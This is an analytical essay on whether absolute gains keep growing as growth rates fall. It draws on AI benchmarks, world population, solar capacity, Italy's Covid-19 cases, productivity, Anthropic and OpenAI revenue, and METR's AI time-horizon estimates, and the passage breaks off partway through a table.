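Mollick's March 2026 essay *The Shape of the Thing* plotted scores on four AI tests and described the improvement as exponential, with few signs of a slowdown until models reach the top possible score. A blog post, *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, objected that an exponential curve does not belong on such a chart. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, scores ran from about 12 to about 94 percent, and the eight most recent models all fell below the fitted exponential curve. The blogger judged by eye that a straight line would have fitted better and a logistic curve better still.

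On GDPval, where experts compare AI work with the work of experienced professionals, the exponential curve fitted five points closely and had a doubling time of 237 days. The curve was at 87 percent in early March, so it would have passed 100 percent in late April.

The blogger is right about the scores, which can't grow exponentially for long because they are capped at 100 percent. A score of 12 percent can double only three times, to 96 percent. A model at 94 percent can gain at most 6 more points, however much it improves.

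But the blogger also took the GPQA scores at face value as evidence that AI improvement is slowing, which doesn't follow. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly (right answers per wrong answer) triple every year. Starting from 12 percent, its score would rise to 29, 55, 79, 92 and then 97 percent. The score follows an S-curve, with yearly gains of 17, 26, 24, 13 and 5 points, even though the odds improve by the same factor every year. If that factor grew each year, the score would level off even sooner.

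Scores far from the ceiling are better evidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by academics, no model on Mollick's chart had reached 40 percent, and the blogger saw no sign that gains in points were growing, which the ceiling can't explain. But the chart had only nine models, too few to tell a straight line from a gentle curve.

Many benchmarks have already reached the flat part of the curve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, meaning their scores no longer reliably separated the best models. It checked whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models was larger than the expected noise. Top models can also bunch together at a low score, which the paper calls stagnation, and a new kind of model may then pull ahead.

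Developers tend to drop tests once top models score close to the maximum. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores for two such older tests, MMLU and MATH-500, and favoured harder ones such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. A long record of AI scores is therefore a series of short S-curves on different tests, and the flat end of each curve mostly reflects how hard that test's questions were.

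### S-curves on top of S-curves

Technologies have real ceilings too. People who doubt that AI progress will continue often say that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-curves. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander agrees that every process eventually reaches a limit, but points out that this may not happen soon. He lists forecasters who expected a levelling-off too early, including UN demographers who kept predicting that falling birth rates were about to flatten out, and a team that fitted curves to AI time horizons.

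Such errors happen partly because a new technology can take over when an old one reaches its limit. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved, levelled off and gave way to a better one. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

Suppose a second technology joins the one with a ceiling of 1,000 in year 7. It starts at 1, initially doubles every year, and has a ceiling of 10,000. The combined yearly gain reaches 174 in year 11, falls to 114 in year 14, and then climbs to 252 in year 16. A forecaster who said in year 13 that gains had peaked would have been right about the first technology but wrong about the total. The second technology would have been easy to overlook, since it made up only 2 percent of the combined level at the end of year 11.

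Stacking does not refute the claim that growth must end, because someone has to invent and pay for each new technology. But a forecaster who expects gains to peak soon has to explain both why the current technology is near its limit and why no successor will arrive in time.

For a trend that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which says to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, the law gives it a median of seven more years and a 22 percent chance of ending within two. If it began in 2017, the other start date the essay considers, that chance is 18 percent. The answer also depends on what counts as the trend, since the doubling time could stop being steady within two years while gains could still keep growing for decades.

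## What happened to population, solar power, epidemics and productivity?

### World population

The world's population growth rate peaked in 1963, at 2.28 percent a year. The number of people added each year did not peak until 1990, at 93.7 million, up from 72.9 million in 1963. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) lists these United Nations estimates.

Gains grow as long as the growth rate falls by less than its own square each year. Between 1963 and 1990 the rate fell by an average of 0.019 percentage points a year. This was less than its square, which fell from 0.052 to 0.031 points, so by this test gains should have grown. In the 1990s the rate fell by 0.041 points a year, more than its square, which fell from 0.031 to 0.018. Gains should therefore have shrunk, and by 2000 they were down to 83.5 million.

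The results are less consistent over shorter periods. The third column of the table uses the quick version of the test, in which a yearly rise of less than 1 means that gains are growing.

| Period | Growth rate | Yearly rise in 1/growth rate | People added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 to 1978 | 2.28% to 1.74% | 0.90 | 72.9 to 74.8 million |
| 1978 to 1990 | 1.74% to 1.76% | −0.04 | 74.8 to 93.7 million |
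| 1990 to 2000 | 1.76% to 1.35% | 1.70 | 93.7 to 83.5 million |
| 2000 to 2012 | 1.35% to 1.27% | 0.42 | 83.5 to 91.3 million |
| 2012 to 2023 | 1.27% to 0.87% | 3.27 | 91.3 to 70.5 million |

Until 1978 the growth rate fell almost as fast as the limit allows, and the yearly gain hardly changed. Nearly all the increase in the yearly gain came in the next twelve years, when the growth rate stayed about the same. The lag between the two peaks is therefore mostly due to this pause in the slowdown.

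The yearly gain also rose a second time, growing for most of the twelve years after 2000, though it did not pass its earlier record. One likely reason is that the large generations born in the 1980s were having children of their own. Our World in Data's *Population Growth* attributes similar ups and downs in the number of young children to this kind of echo. Covid-19 deepened the latest fall in the yearly gain, but more than half of that fall had happened by 2019.

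Comparing whole doublings hides changes in the yearly gain. According to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023), the population grew from 2.5 to 5 billion in 37 years, between 1950 and 1987. The UN projections listed by Statistics Times show it reaching 10 billion at about the end of 2060, 74 years later. The second doubling would add twice as many people in twice the time, so the average gain in both would be about 68 million a year. Yet within the second doubling, the yearly gain climbs to 94 million and then drops to 25 million.

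### Solar power

Solar power started out growing much faster. World capacity tripled from about 8 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) in 2007 to 24 GW at the end of 2009. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA) research programme IEA PVPS, gives the additions and totals since then. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Added (GW) | Total at year end (GW) | Growth of the total | Growth needed for larger additions than the year before |
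|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 17 | 41 | 71% | – |
| 2011 | 32 | 72 | 78% | 41% |
| 2012 | 30 | 102 | 42% | 44% |
| 2013 | 38 | 140 | 37% | 29% |
| 2014 | 40 | 180 | 29% | 27% |
| 2015 | 51 | 231 | 28% | 22% |
| 2016 | 77 | 308 | 33% | 22% |
| 2017 | 103 | 411 | 33% | 25% |
| 2018 | 109 | 520 | 27% | 25% |
| 2019 | 114 | 634 | 22% | 21% |
| 2020 | 146 | 780 | 23% | 18% |
| 2021 | 173 | 953 | 22% | 19% |
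| 2022 | 242 | 1,202 | 25% | 18% |
| 2023 | 465 | 1,674 | 39% | 20% |
| 2024 | 602 | 2,276 | 36% | 28% |
| 2025 | 698 | 2,974 | 31% | 26% |

Annual growth in solar capacity fell from 78 percent in 2011 to 22 percent in 2019, while yearly additions rose from 32 to 114 GW. Additions shrank only in 2012, when growth was just below the rate needed to match the previous year's additions. In 2018 and 2019, growth was only slightly above the required rate.

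Then growth picked up. The six doublings of solar capacity up to the end of 2025 took about 1.5, 2.4, 2.5, 3.1, 2.9 and 2.4 years, interpolating between year-end totals. Each took less than twice as long as the one before, so the average gain per year rose every time. Each of the last two was shorter than the one before it, so solar capacity has recently accelerated in the forecasters' sense too.

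Headlines about slowing solar growth can describe yearly additions rather than total capacity. *Global Solar Market Outlook 2026-2030* (2026), from the trade association SolarPower Europe, reports that growth in yearly additions dropped from 85 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025. Because additions still rose each year, the gains in total capacity kept growing. The growth in additions slowed in absolute terms as well as in percentage terms, since on these figures they rose by about 208 GW in 2023, 143 GW in 2024 and 69 GW in 2025.

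SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall from 664 GW in 2025 to 612 GW in 2026. China stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar projects in June 2025, and developers had rushed to finish theirs before the deadline. Total capacity would still grow by about 21 percent in 2026, but matching the additions of 2025 would take growth of about 23 percent. The association calls the drop in additions the first in over 20 years, although IEA PVPS shows a small dip in 2012. It expects additions to recover to 864 GW by 2030, so 2025 may be a temporary peak like the one in 2011.

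Organisations count solar capacity very differently. For capacity added in 2025, IEA PVPS counts 698 GW, SolarPower Europe 664 GW and the IEA itself 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The International Renewable Energy Agency counts only 511 GW, according to pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026). One reason is that some countries report the capacity of the panels and others report the smaller amount of power that can reach the grid. IEA PVPS converts all figures to panel capacity, and 90 GW of its total is an expert guess, mostly to correct for this difference in China's reporting.

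The IEA PVPS, SolarPower Europe and IRENA series each show solar additions rising in 2025. But comparing the 2024 figure from IEA PVPS with the 2025 figure from IRENA gives an apparent drop of 15 percent.

### Why energy forecasters kept expecting flat additions

The IEA publishes scenarios for the world's energy supply every year. For a long time, each new edition started from the latest, higher level of solar additions and showed them levelling off at once. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these scenarios with the actual figures.

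Some editions projected a decline in solar additions. In the 2015 edition's central scenario, additions stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The world had already passed that level by the end of 2014, and by 2025 it was adding 18 times as much. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the 2018 edition still projected a steady fall in additions until 2035.

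A scenario is not quite a forecast, because it assumes particular policies. But the 2016 scenario criticised in Mother Jones' *In 2002, the IEA Predicted Solar Was Going Nowhere* (2017) already included the pledges countries had made in Paris. The errors were also specific to renewables. A study of every edition from 1993 to 2022, described in pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar power were far too low.

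Flat additions are a less cautious assumption than they may look, because they require the growth rate to start falling immediately, and as fast as it can without the gains shrinking. If additions had stayed at their 2017 level, the world would have had 1,235 GW of solar capacity at the end of 2025, less than half the real total. If the 2017 growth rate had continued, the total would have been about 4,100 GW, almost 40 percent too high. The real total was between the two projections, but closer to the exponential one.

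### Italy's first wave of Covid-19

An epidemic can go through the whole sequence in a month. Italy's Civil Protection Department published a running total of confirmed cases every day in spring 2020. Weekly figures smooth out the effect of weekends on testing.

| Week ending | Total cases | New cases that week | Growth over the week | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 7 | 5,883 | 4,755 | 422% | 2.9 days |
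| March 14 | 21,157 | 15,274 | 260% | 3.8 days |
| March 21 | 53,578 | 32,421 | 153% | 5.2 days |
| March 28 | 92,472 | 38,894 | 73% | 8.9 days |
| April 4 | 124,632 | 32,160 | 35% | 16.3 days |

In Italy, the doubling time of total cases tripled between the first week and the fourth, while the number of new cases per week rose eightfold. After a week in which total cases grew 153 percent, any growth above about 61 percent meant more new cases than the week before, and total cases grew 73 percent. The following week the threshold was 42 percent and total cases grew 35 percent, so the number of new cases fell.

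New cases peaked at 6,557 on March 21, eleven days after the whole country went into lockdown. Infections must have peaked earlier, since people take days to develop symptoms and get a test result. The counts also missed many infected people who never had a test.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

Few people can judge exponential growth by intuition, and their judgments depend heavily on how it is described to them. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, ran an online experiment on March 25 and 26, 2020, with 459 students at Swiss universities. They excluded students of science, technology and mathematics, and asked the others not to use calculators.

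The students read about an invented outbreak with 974 cases. Half learned that cases were growing by 26 percent a day, and the other half that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. Measures such as distancing would slow this to 9 percent a day, or a doubling every eight days. Half of each group then estimated how many cases there would be in 30 days, with and without the measures, and how many cases the measures would avoid. The rest estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases and how much time the measures would gain.

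| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rates | Median answer, doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days without measures | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days with measures | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases that the measures avoid | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days gained before a million cases | about 50 | 60 | 50 |

Without measures, the outbreak doubles ten times in 30 days. The students' median answer amounted to about four doublings when they saw a growth rate and about eight when they saw a doubling time. Ninety percent of the first group guessed too low, compared with 67 percent of the second.

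Part of this advantage may come from easier arithmetic, since 30 days divide evenly into ten periods of three. But doubling times also helped when the period was eight days, which doesn't divide evenly into 30, cutting the share of low guesses from 65 to 41 percent. Nearly everyone in both groups guessed too low for the number of cases avoided (94 and 87 percent), and that difference could be due to chance. Asking about time instead of cases helped much more. With doubling times, the median student got all three questions about time right.

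People guessed too low even when they knew this was a common mistake. Among the students who estimated cases, 83 percent of those given growth rates and 91 percent of those given doubling times thought most other participants had guessed too low.

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) discuss several formulas for what people seem to do instead. One mixes true exponential growth with a straight line. If cases rose every day by 26 percent of the original 974, there would be about 8,570 after 30 days. The median guess of 15,000 is far closer to that than to a million. People who think this way assume that the daily gain will stay roughly the same. The IEA's scenarios made a similar assumption about solar power, though nobody has shown that intuition was the reason.

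The students were even worse at judging a slowdown. Some of them estimated how many cases the measures would avoid before making their two forecasts. Of these students, 66 percent of those given growth rates and 76 percent of those given doubling times estimated a number smaller than the gap between their own forecasts. This is a reason to distrust quick impressions of the effect of a longer doubling time.

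### Productivity and constant gains

Some economists think that productivity's absolute gains stay constant as its growth rate falls, which puts it exactly on the boundary between growing and shrinking gains. They mean total factor productivity, which The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes as a technology multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists take the growth of output, subtract what more capital and labour explain, and attribute the rest to productivity.

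Growth theory usually assumes that productivity rises by a roughly constant percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it rises by a roughly constant amount, and concludes, "New ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it." In the usual model, productivity after t years is A × (1 + g)^t, where A is its starting level and g is a fixed growth rate. In Philippon's model, it is A + bt, where b is a fixed yearly gain.

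Productivity would then grow like the money in the jar that receives $100 a year, at a percentage rate that keeps falling. NYU Stern's *How Should We Assess Economic Growth?* explains that economists have often taken such a fall as a sign that innovation is declining, whereas Philippon's view is that innovation has not changed.

Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to American data from 1947 to 1983, then compared both with the data up to 2019. According to the newspaper column *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, the line kept fitting, while the exponential curve rose far above the real figures. This is a better test than comparing how well each fits a single period, because the two can be hard to distinguish over that period. For example, if a line and an exponential curve both rise from 100 to 172 over 36 years, they never differ by more than about 4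 percent. After another 36 years, the exponential curve is 21 percent higher.

Philippon also found that the additive model beat the exponential one in every country with data, and that American productivity had grown in a straight line for 90 years. The euro area did slow down by this standard, from the late 1990s. A follow-up paper, *Is Growth Additive?* by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), starts by assuming that the additive model is unlikely and finds that the American data favour it anyway. Professional forecasts and productivity series from other countries also fit the additive model better. Philippon co-wrote both papers, so this confirmation is less independent than one from other economists would be.

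The additive model is weakest over the longer history. To cover the years since 1650, Philippon needs three straight lines, with breaks around 1830 and 1930. If each line is steeper than the last, as the rise in living standards suggests, then productivity gains have grown in jumps over the centuries. Such lines can approximate an exponential or even a superexponential curve. The additive model may therefore be the better guide to the next twenty years but be of little use for the next two hundred, unless somebody can explain what causes the breaks.

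Whether the gains are constant also depends on how economists define productivity. They can measure technology by how much it multiplies the output of capital and labour together, as Philippon does, or by how much more effective it makes each worker. If capital accounts for a third of income, a common textbook assumption, the second measure equals the first raised to the power 1.5. So when the first rises in a straight line, the second rises by a larger amount each year.

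Output per worker follows the same power if capital keeps up with output. Each doubling would then take about 1.6 times as long as the last, which is below the limit of 2. Philippon can therefore predict that living standards will improve by a larger amount each year even as their growth rate falls towards zero.

### Why some gains kept growing and others stopped

The size of a slowdown is a poor guide to what happens to yearly gains. Solar power's growth rate fell by 72 percent between 2011 and 2019, but yearly additions more than tripled because capacity grew almost thirteenfold. The world population's growth rate fell by only 23 percent in the 1990s, but yearly gains shrank by a tenth because the population grew by only 16 percent.

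But fast growth alone does not ensure that absolute gains keep growing. Italy's cases were growing much faster than solar power ever did, yet from mid-March their growth rate more than halved each week. Lockdown affected everyone at once, and more cases did not weaken its effect.

In solar power, the industry's growth led to further growth. Manufacturers built more factories, and panel prices in China fell by more than 60 percent from their early 2023 level, according to IEA PVPS. The lower prices encouraged people to install more panels. A larger population also produces more births, other things being equal, but families had fewer children, and this eventually outweighed the growing number of parents. If Philippon is right about productivity, existing knowledge does not speed up the discovery of new knowledge, and gains stay level as long as nothing else changes.

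The factors that drive or limit growth can change while absolute gains are still growing. IEA PVPS reports that in more and more countries, permits and grid connections now hold solar power back more than the price of panels. Cheaper panels do little to ease either constraint, so growth over the past decade is weaker evidence about the next decade than we might expect from the length of the record.

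## Do AI revenue and spending still show growing gains?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, took in $5.4 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Its revenue had risen by $6.8 billion the quarter before, so its absolute gain shrank even though revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a larger gain in the third quarter than in the second.

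Money works well for this test because an extra billion dollars is the same amount whether a company starts from two billion or twenty, but the way companies count it makes the test harder.

### Anthropic's quarterly revenue

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. The table's 2026 quarters and 2025 totals come from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. Figures for parts of 2025 come from The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, Fortune (2026), and Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). Revenue for the first and last quarters of 2025 is calculated by subtraction, and the other columns are also calculated.

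| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Gain ($ billion) | Growth | Growth needed for a larger gain than the quarter before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | – | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 109% | – |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 0.60 | 76% | 52% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 0.66 | 48% | 43% |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 2.69 | 132% | 32% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 6.82 | 144% | 57% |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 5.40 | 47% | 59% |

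Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in one quarter, so it had to grow by more than 59 percent in the next to produce a larger dollar gain. That required revenue of about $18.4 billion, and Anthropic fell $1.4 billion short. At each quarter's average growth rate, revenue's doubling time rose from 2.3 months to 5.4 months.

Growth was almost the same in the last quarter of 2025 (48 percent) and the third quarter of 2026 (47 percent), but the gain grew in the first case and shrank in the second. This is because growth had slowed from 76 percent the quarter before in the first case, and from 144 percent in the second.

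Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* points out that the increase was still substantial in absolute terms. The increase was also smaller than the previous one.

Year-over-year comparisons give the opposite answer. Anthropic's revenue was $10.8 billion higher than a year earlier in the second quarter and $15.6 billion higher in the third, so the yearly gain was still growing. It will keep growing as long as revenue rises by more each quarter than it did in the same quarter a year earlier, and in the third quarter of 2025 it rose by only $0.6 billion. A yearly comparison can therefore hide a slowdown for several quarters.

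### Why one smaller gain is not a trend

The last two quarterly gains allow only one comparison, and it depends heavily on second-quarter revenue, because extra revenue in that quarter makes its gain larger and the next one smaller. The two gains would have been equal if customers had spent $0.47 billion of their second-quarter money (4 percent of that quarter's revenue) one quarter later.

Anthropic's record is another reason for caution. Its quarterly growth fell steadily during 2025, from 109 percent to 76 and then to 48, but rose to 132 percent in the next quarter.

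Lower prices explain part of the smaller gain. Anthropic estimated that price cuts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. Adding that back would raise the gain to $6.0 billion, still less than $6.8 billion.

A shortage of computing power may explain some of the rest. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and customers wanted more than it had. If the shortage limited sales, third-quarter revenue partly reflects how many chips Anthropic ordered in 2025 and is a poor measure of demand. But Anthropic also warned investors that growth would slow, possibly sharply, and a shortage cannot fully explain that expectation.

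To add more in the fourth quarter than in the third, Anthropic needs to grow by more than 32 percent, to about $22.4 billion.

### What run rates add and distort

Investors who don't want to wait for quarterly accounts look at the *run rate*, or annualised revenue, which is what a company would earn in a year if sales stayed at their latest level. Ehsan explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees.

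Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, by Sacra's estimate, and $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts it at $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. The run rate therefore rose by an average of $8 billion a month through July, $3 billion a month in August and September, and $10 billion in October. The slowdown looks more temporary than lasting, though a single good month or bad quarter is weak evidence either way.

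Some investors had already cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion, presumably meaning the run rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. The run rate passed that level in October. Before the October figure came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

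October's run rate also gives a rough idea of how much sales must rise for the quarterly gain to keep growing. The run rate annualizes roughly the past month's sales, so $81 billion a year means about $6.75 billion in October. If the run rate rose by another $10 billion in each of the next two months, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $22.8 billion, and the gain would be slightly larger than in the third quarter. If it stayed at $81 billion, revenue would be about $20.3 billion and the gain would shrink to $3.3 billion.

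A run rate exaggerates short-term changes. An extra $100 million of usage within the 28 days adds $1.3 billion to Anthropic's run rate, but only $100 million to its revenue for the quarter. Usage fees, which vary more than subscriptions, made up 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Many start-ups calculate their run rate by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. This can make revenue appear to grow when it hasn't, because months have different lengths. If a company sold exactly the same amount every day, its run rate would be 11 percent higher in March than in February. Anthropic's 28-day window avoids this problem for usage fees, and it always contains the same number of weekends.

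### Gross, net and OpenAI's missing $20 billion

When a customer buys access to Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon keeps a fee. If the customer pays $100 and the fee is $20, Anthropic reports revenue of $100 and a cost of $20 (gross counting), though it could instead report revenue of $80 (net counting).

Choosing net over gross counting wouldn't affect the test if the fees always took the same share of revenue. Every level and every gain would be smaller by the same factor, so growth rates would be identical and gains would grow or shrink in the same quarters. The choice matters when the share changes. Cloud partners' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

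Fees to these and other sales partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, when Anthropic's whole budget for sales, marketing and partners was $120 million. Anthropic's gross half-year revenue grew 14-fold. Subtracting partner fees lowers that to between 11.7- and 12.9-fold, depending on how much of the $120 million went to partners. Most of the growth would therefore remain if revenue were counted net.

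In late September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached $70 billion. The Financial Times then found that OpenAI had told investors the figure was approaching $50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*. OpenAI leaves out sales that partners make for it, and its investors had tried to produce a figure comparable with Anthropic's. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure, which CNBC put at $68 billion, included gross revenue from partnerships.

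According to Business Today, investors believed that OpenAI's revenue had been at $40 billion in August, heard that it had since grown by 70 percent, and calculated that it had reached $68 billion. But if revenue was at $50 billion after growing by 70 percent, it had started from about $29 billion. The gain was then $21 billion instead of $28 billion, at the same growth rate. Subtracting the old $40 billion from the new $50 billion would understate the gain as $10 billion, because the two figures count different things.

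Whether OpenAI's doubling time got shorter also depends on which figure is used. Its run rate was $5.5 billion in December 2024 and $10 billion in June 2025, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's annualized revenue hits $10 billion*, so it was doubling about every 7 months.

| Run rate assumed for September 2026 | Doubling time since June 2025 | Average gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 6.5 months | $2.7 billion |
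| $70 billion | 5.3 months | $4.0 billion |

The average gain in the first half of 2025 was about $0.75 billion a month, so gains grew whether we use the $50 billion or the $70 billion figure. Doubling times clearly shortened with the $70 billion figure but hardly changed with the $50 billion one. Even that comparison is shaky because the 2025 figure left out Microsoft's licence payments and large one-off deals.

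OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. The same outlet reported in November that third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion. The quarterly gain therefore rose from $1 billion to about $3.3 billion, and the quarterly growth rate rose from 18 to about 49 percent. OpenAI's doubling time shortened in the same quarter that Anthropic's growth slowed.

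OpenAI's quarterly revenue gains may not have kept growing. Its run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If the run rate stayed at $50 billion all quarter, revenue would be $12.5 billion, up $2.5 billion from the previous quarter. That is 25 percent growth, less than the 33 percent needed for a larger gain than the quarter before. But the run rate could have risen by a few billion and still been reported as "about $50 billion".

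### Spending on computing

While Anthropic's revenue gain shrank, its spending on computing grew by more each quarter, both in dollars and as a percentage. Sacra puts that spending at $9.9 billion for the third quarter and $18.8 billion for the first nine months, and says that second-quarter revenue was 2.08 times computing costs. From these figures, spending was about $3.4 billion in the first quarter and $5.6 billion in the second. The quarterly gain therefore rose from $2.2 billion to $4.3 billion, and the growth rate rose from 64 to 78 percent.

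Spending can grow faster than the computing power it buys, though. To relieve its shortage, Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long-term contracts. If all of that spending fell in the third quarter, Anthropic spent less on other computing than it did in the second. If the short-term capacity was also at least 75 percent more expensive than the rest, and other prices stayed the same, the amount of computing Anthropic bought rose by less in the third quarter than in the second. Digitec suspects that a temporary discount from SpaceX ran out, in which case higher prices explain even more of the increase in spending.

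Spending by the largest technology companies shows growing gains more clearly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, an increase of 77 percent, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The planned gain for 2026 is about $315 billion. The gain in 2025 was less than about $220 billion, because the four companies had already spent more than $190 billion in 2024.

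It is less clear whether the doubling time shortened. Spending grew faster in 2026 than in 2025 only if the 2024 total was above about $232 billion, and that total depends on whether it includes leased equipment. The 2026 figure is also planned spending.

Companies sometimes distinguish carefully between dollar growth and percentage growth. In October 2025 Meta told investors to expect "notably larger" dollar growth in its capital spending the next year and "significantly faster" percentage growth in its total expenses, according to The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. The first forecast implies growing gains, and the second implies a shorter doubling time.

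### Estimates of training compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has natural units too, but companies rarely publish it, so outsiders such as Epoch AI have to estimate it.

Spending is a poor substitute. Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing budget for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. That sum covers many experiments as well as each model's final training, and nobody outside the company knows the breakdown.

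Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

If the estimates were always too high by the same factor, they would overstate the size of the gains but still give the right doubling time and correctly show whether gains were growing. An error that changes over time is more serious because it also distorts the doubling time. Suppose estimates show compute growing fourfold a year for two years, or 16-fold in total. If they were accurate at the start and twice too high at the end, the real increase was eightfold, and compute was doubling every eight months instead of every six.

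## Are AI time horizons doubling faster or slower?

AI time horizons have doubled faster since about 2023 than they did before, but there is little evidence that the doubling time has kept shrinking since 2024. Either way, the absolute gains, in hours of human work, have grown each year.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that have a clear test of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies took eight hours.

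METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the length is four hours. When a task has no usable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, as it did for 29 percent of the 228 tasks in its later set (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

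Next, an AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR records how often it succeeds. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, and METR describes this decline with a logistic curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task for a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

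For example, if h is 2 hours and β is 0.86, the curve gives the model an 80 percent chance of completing a 24-minute task, 50 percent for a 2-hour task and 20 percent for a 10-hour task, so its 80 percent horizon is 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were typically about a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

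Finally, METR plots the logarithm of leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### From seven months to less than four

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though they noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, and horizons of up to 27 hours.

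The table shows how many hours each of these doubling times would add in two successive years, starting from a time horizon of one hour, about that of the best models in March 2025.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Added in the first year | Added in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025, for 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 2.3 hours | 7.5 hours |
| January 2026, whole period | 196 days | 2.6 hours | 9.6 hours |
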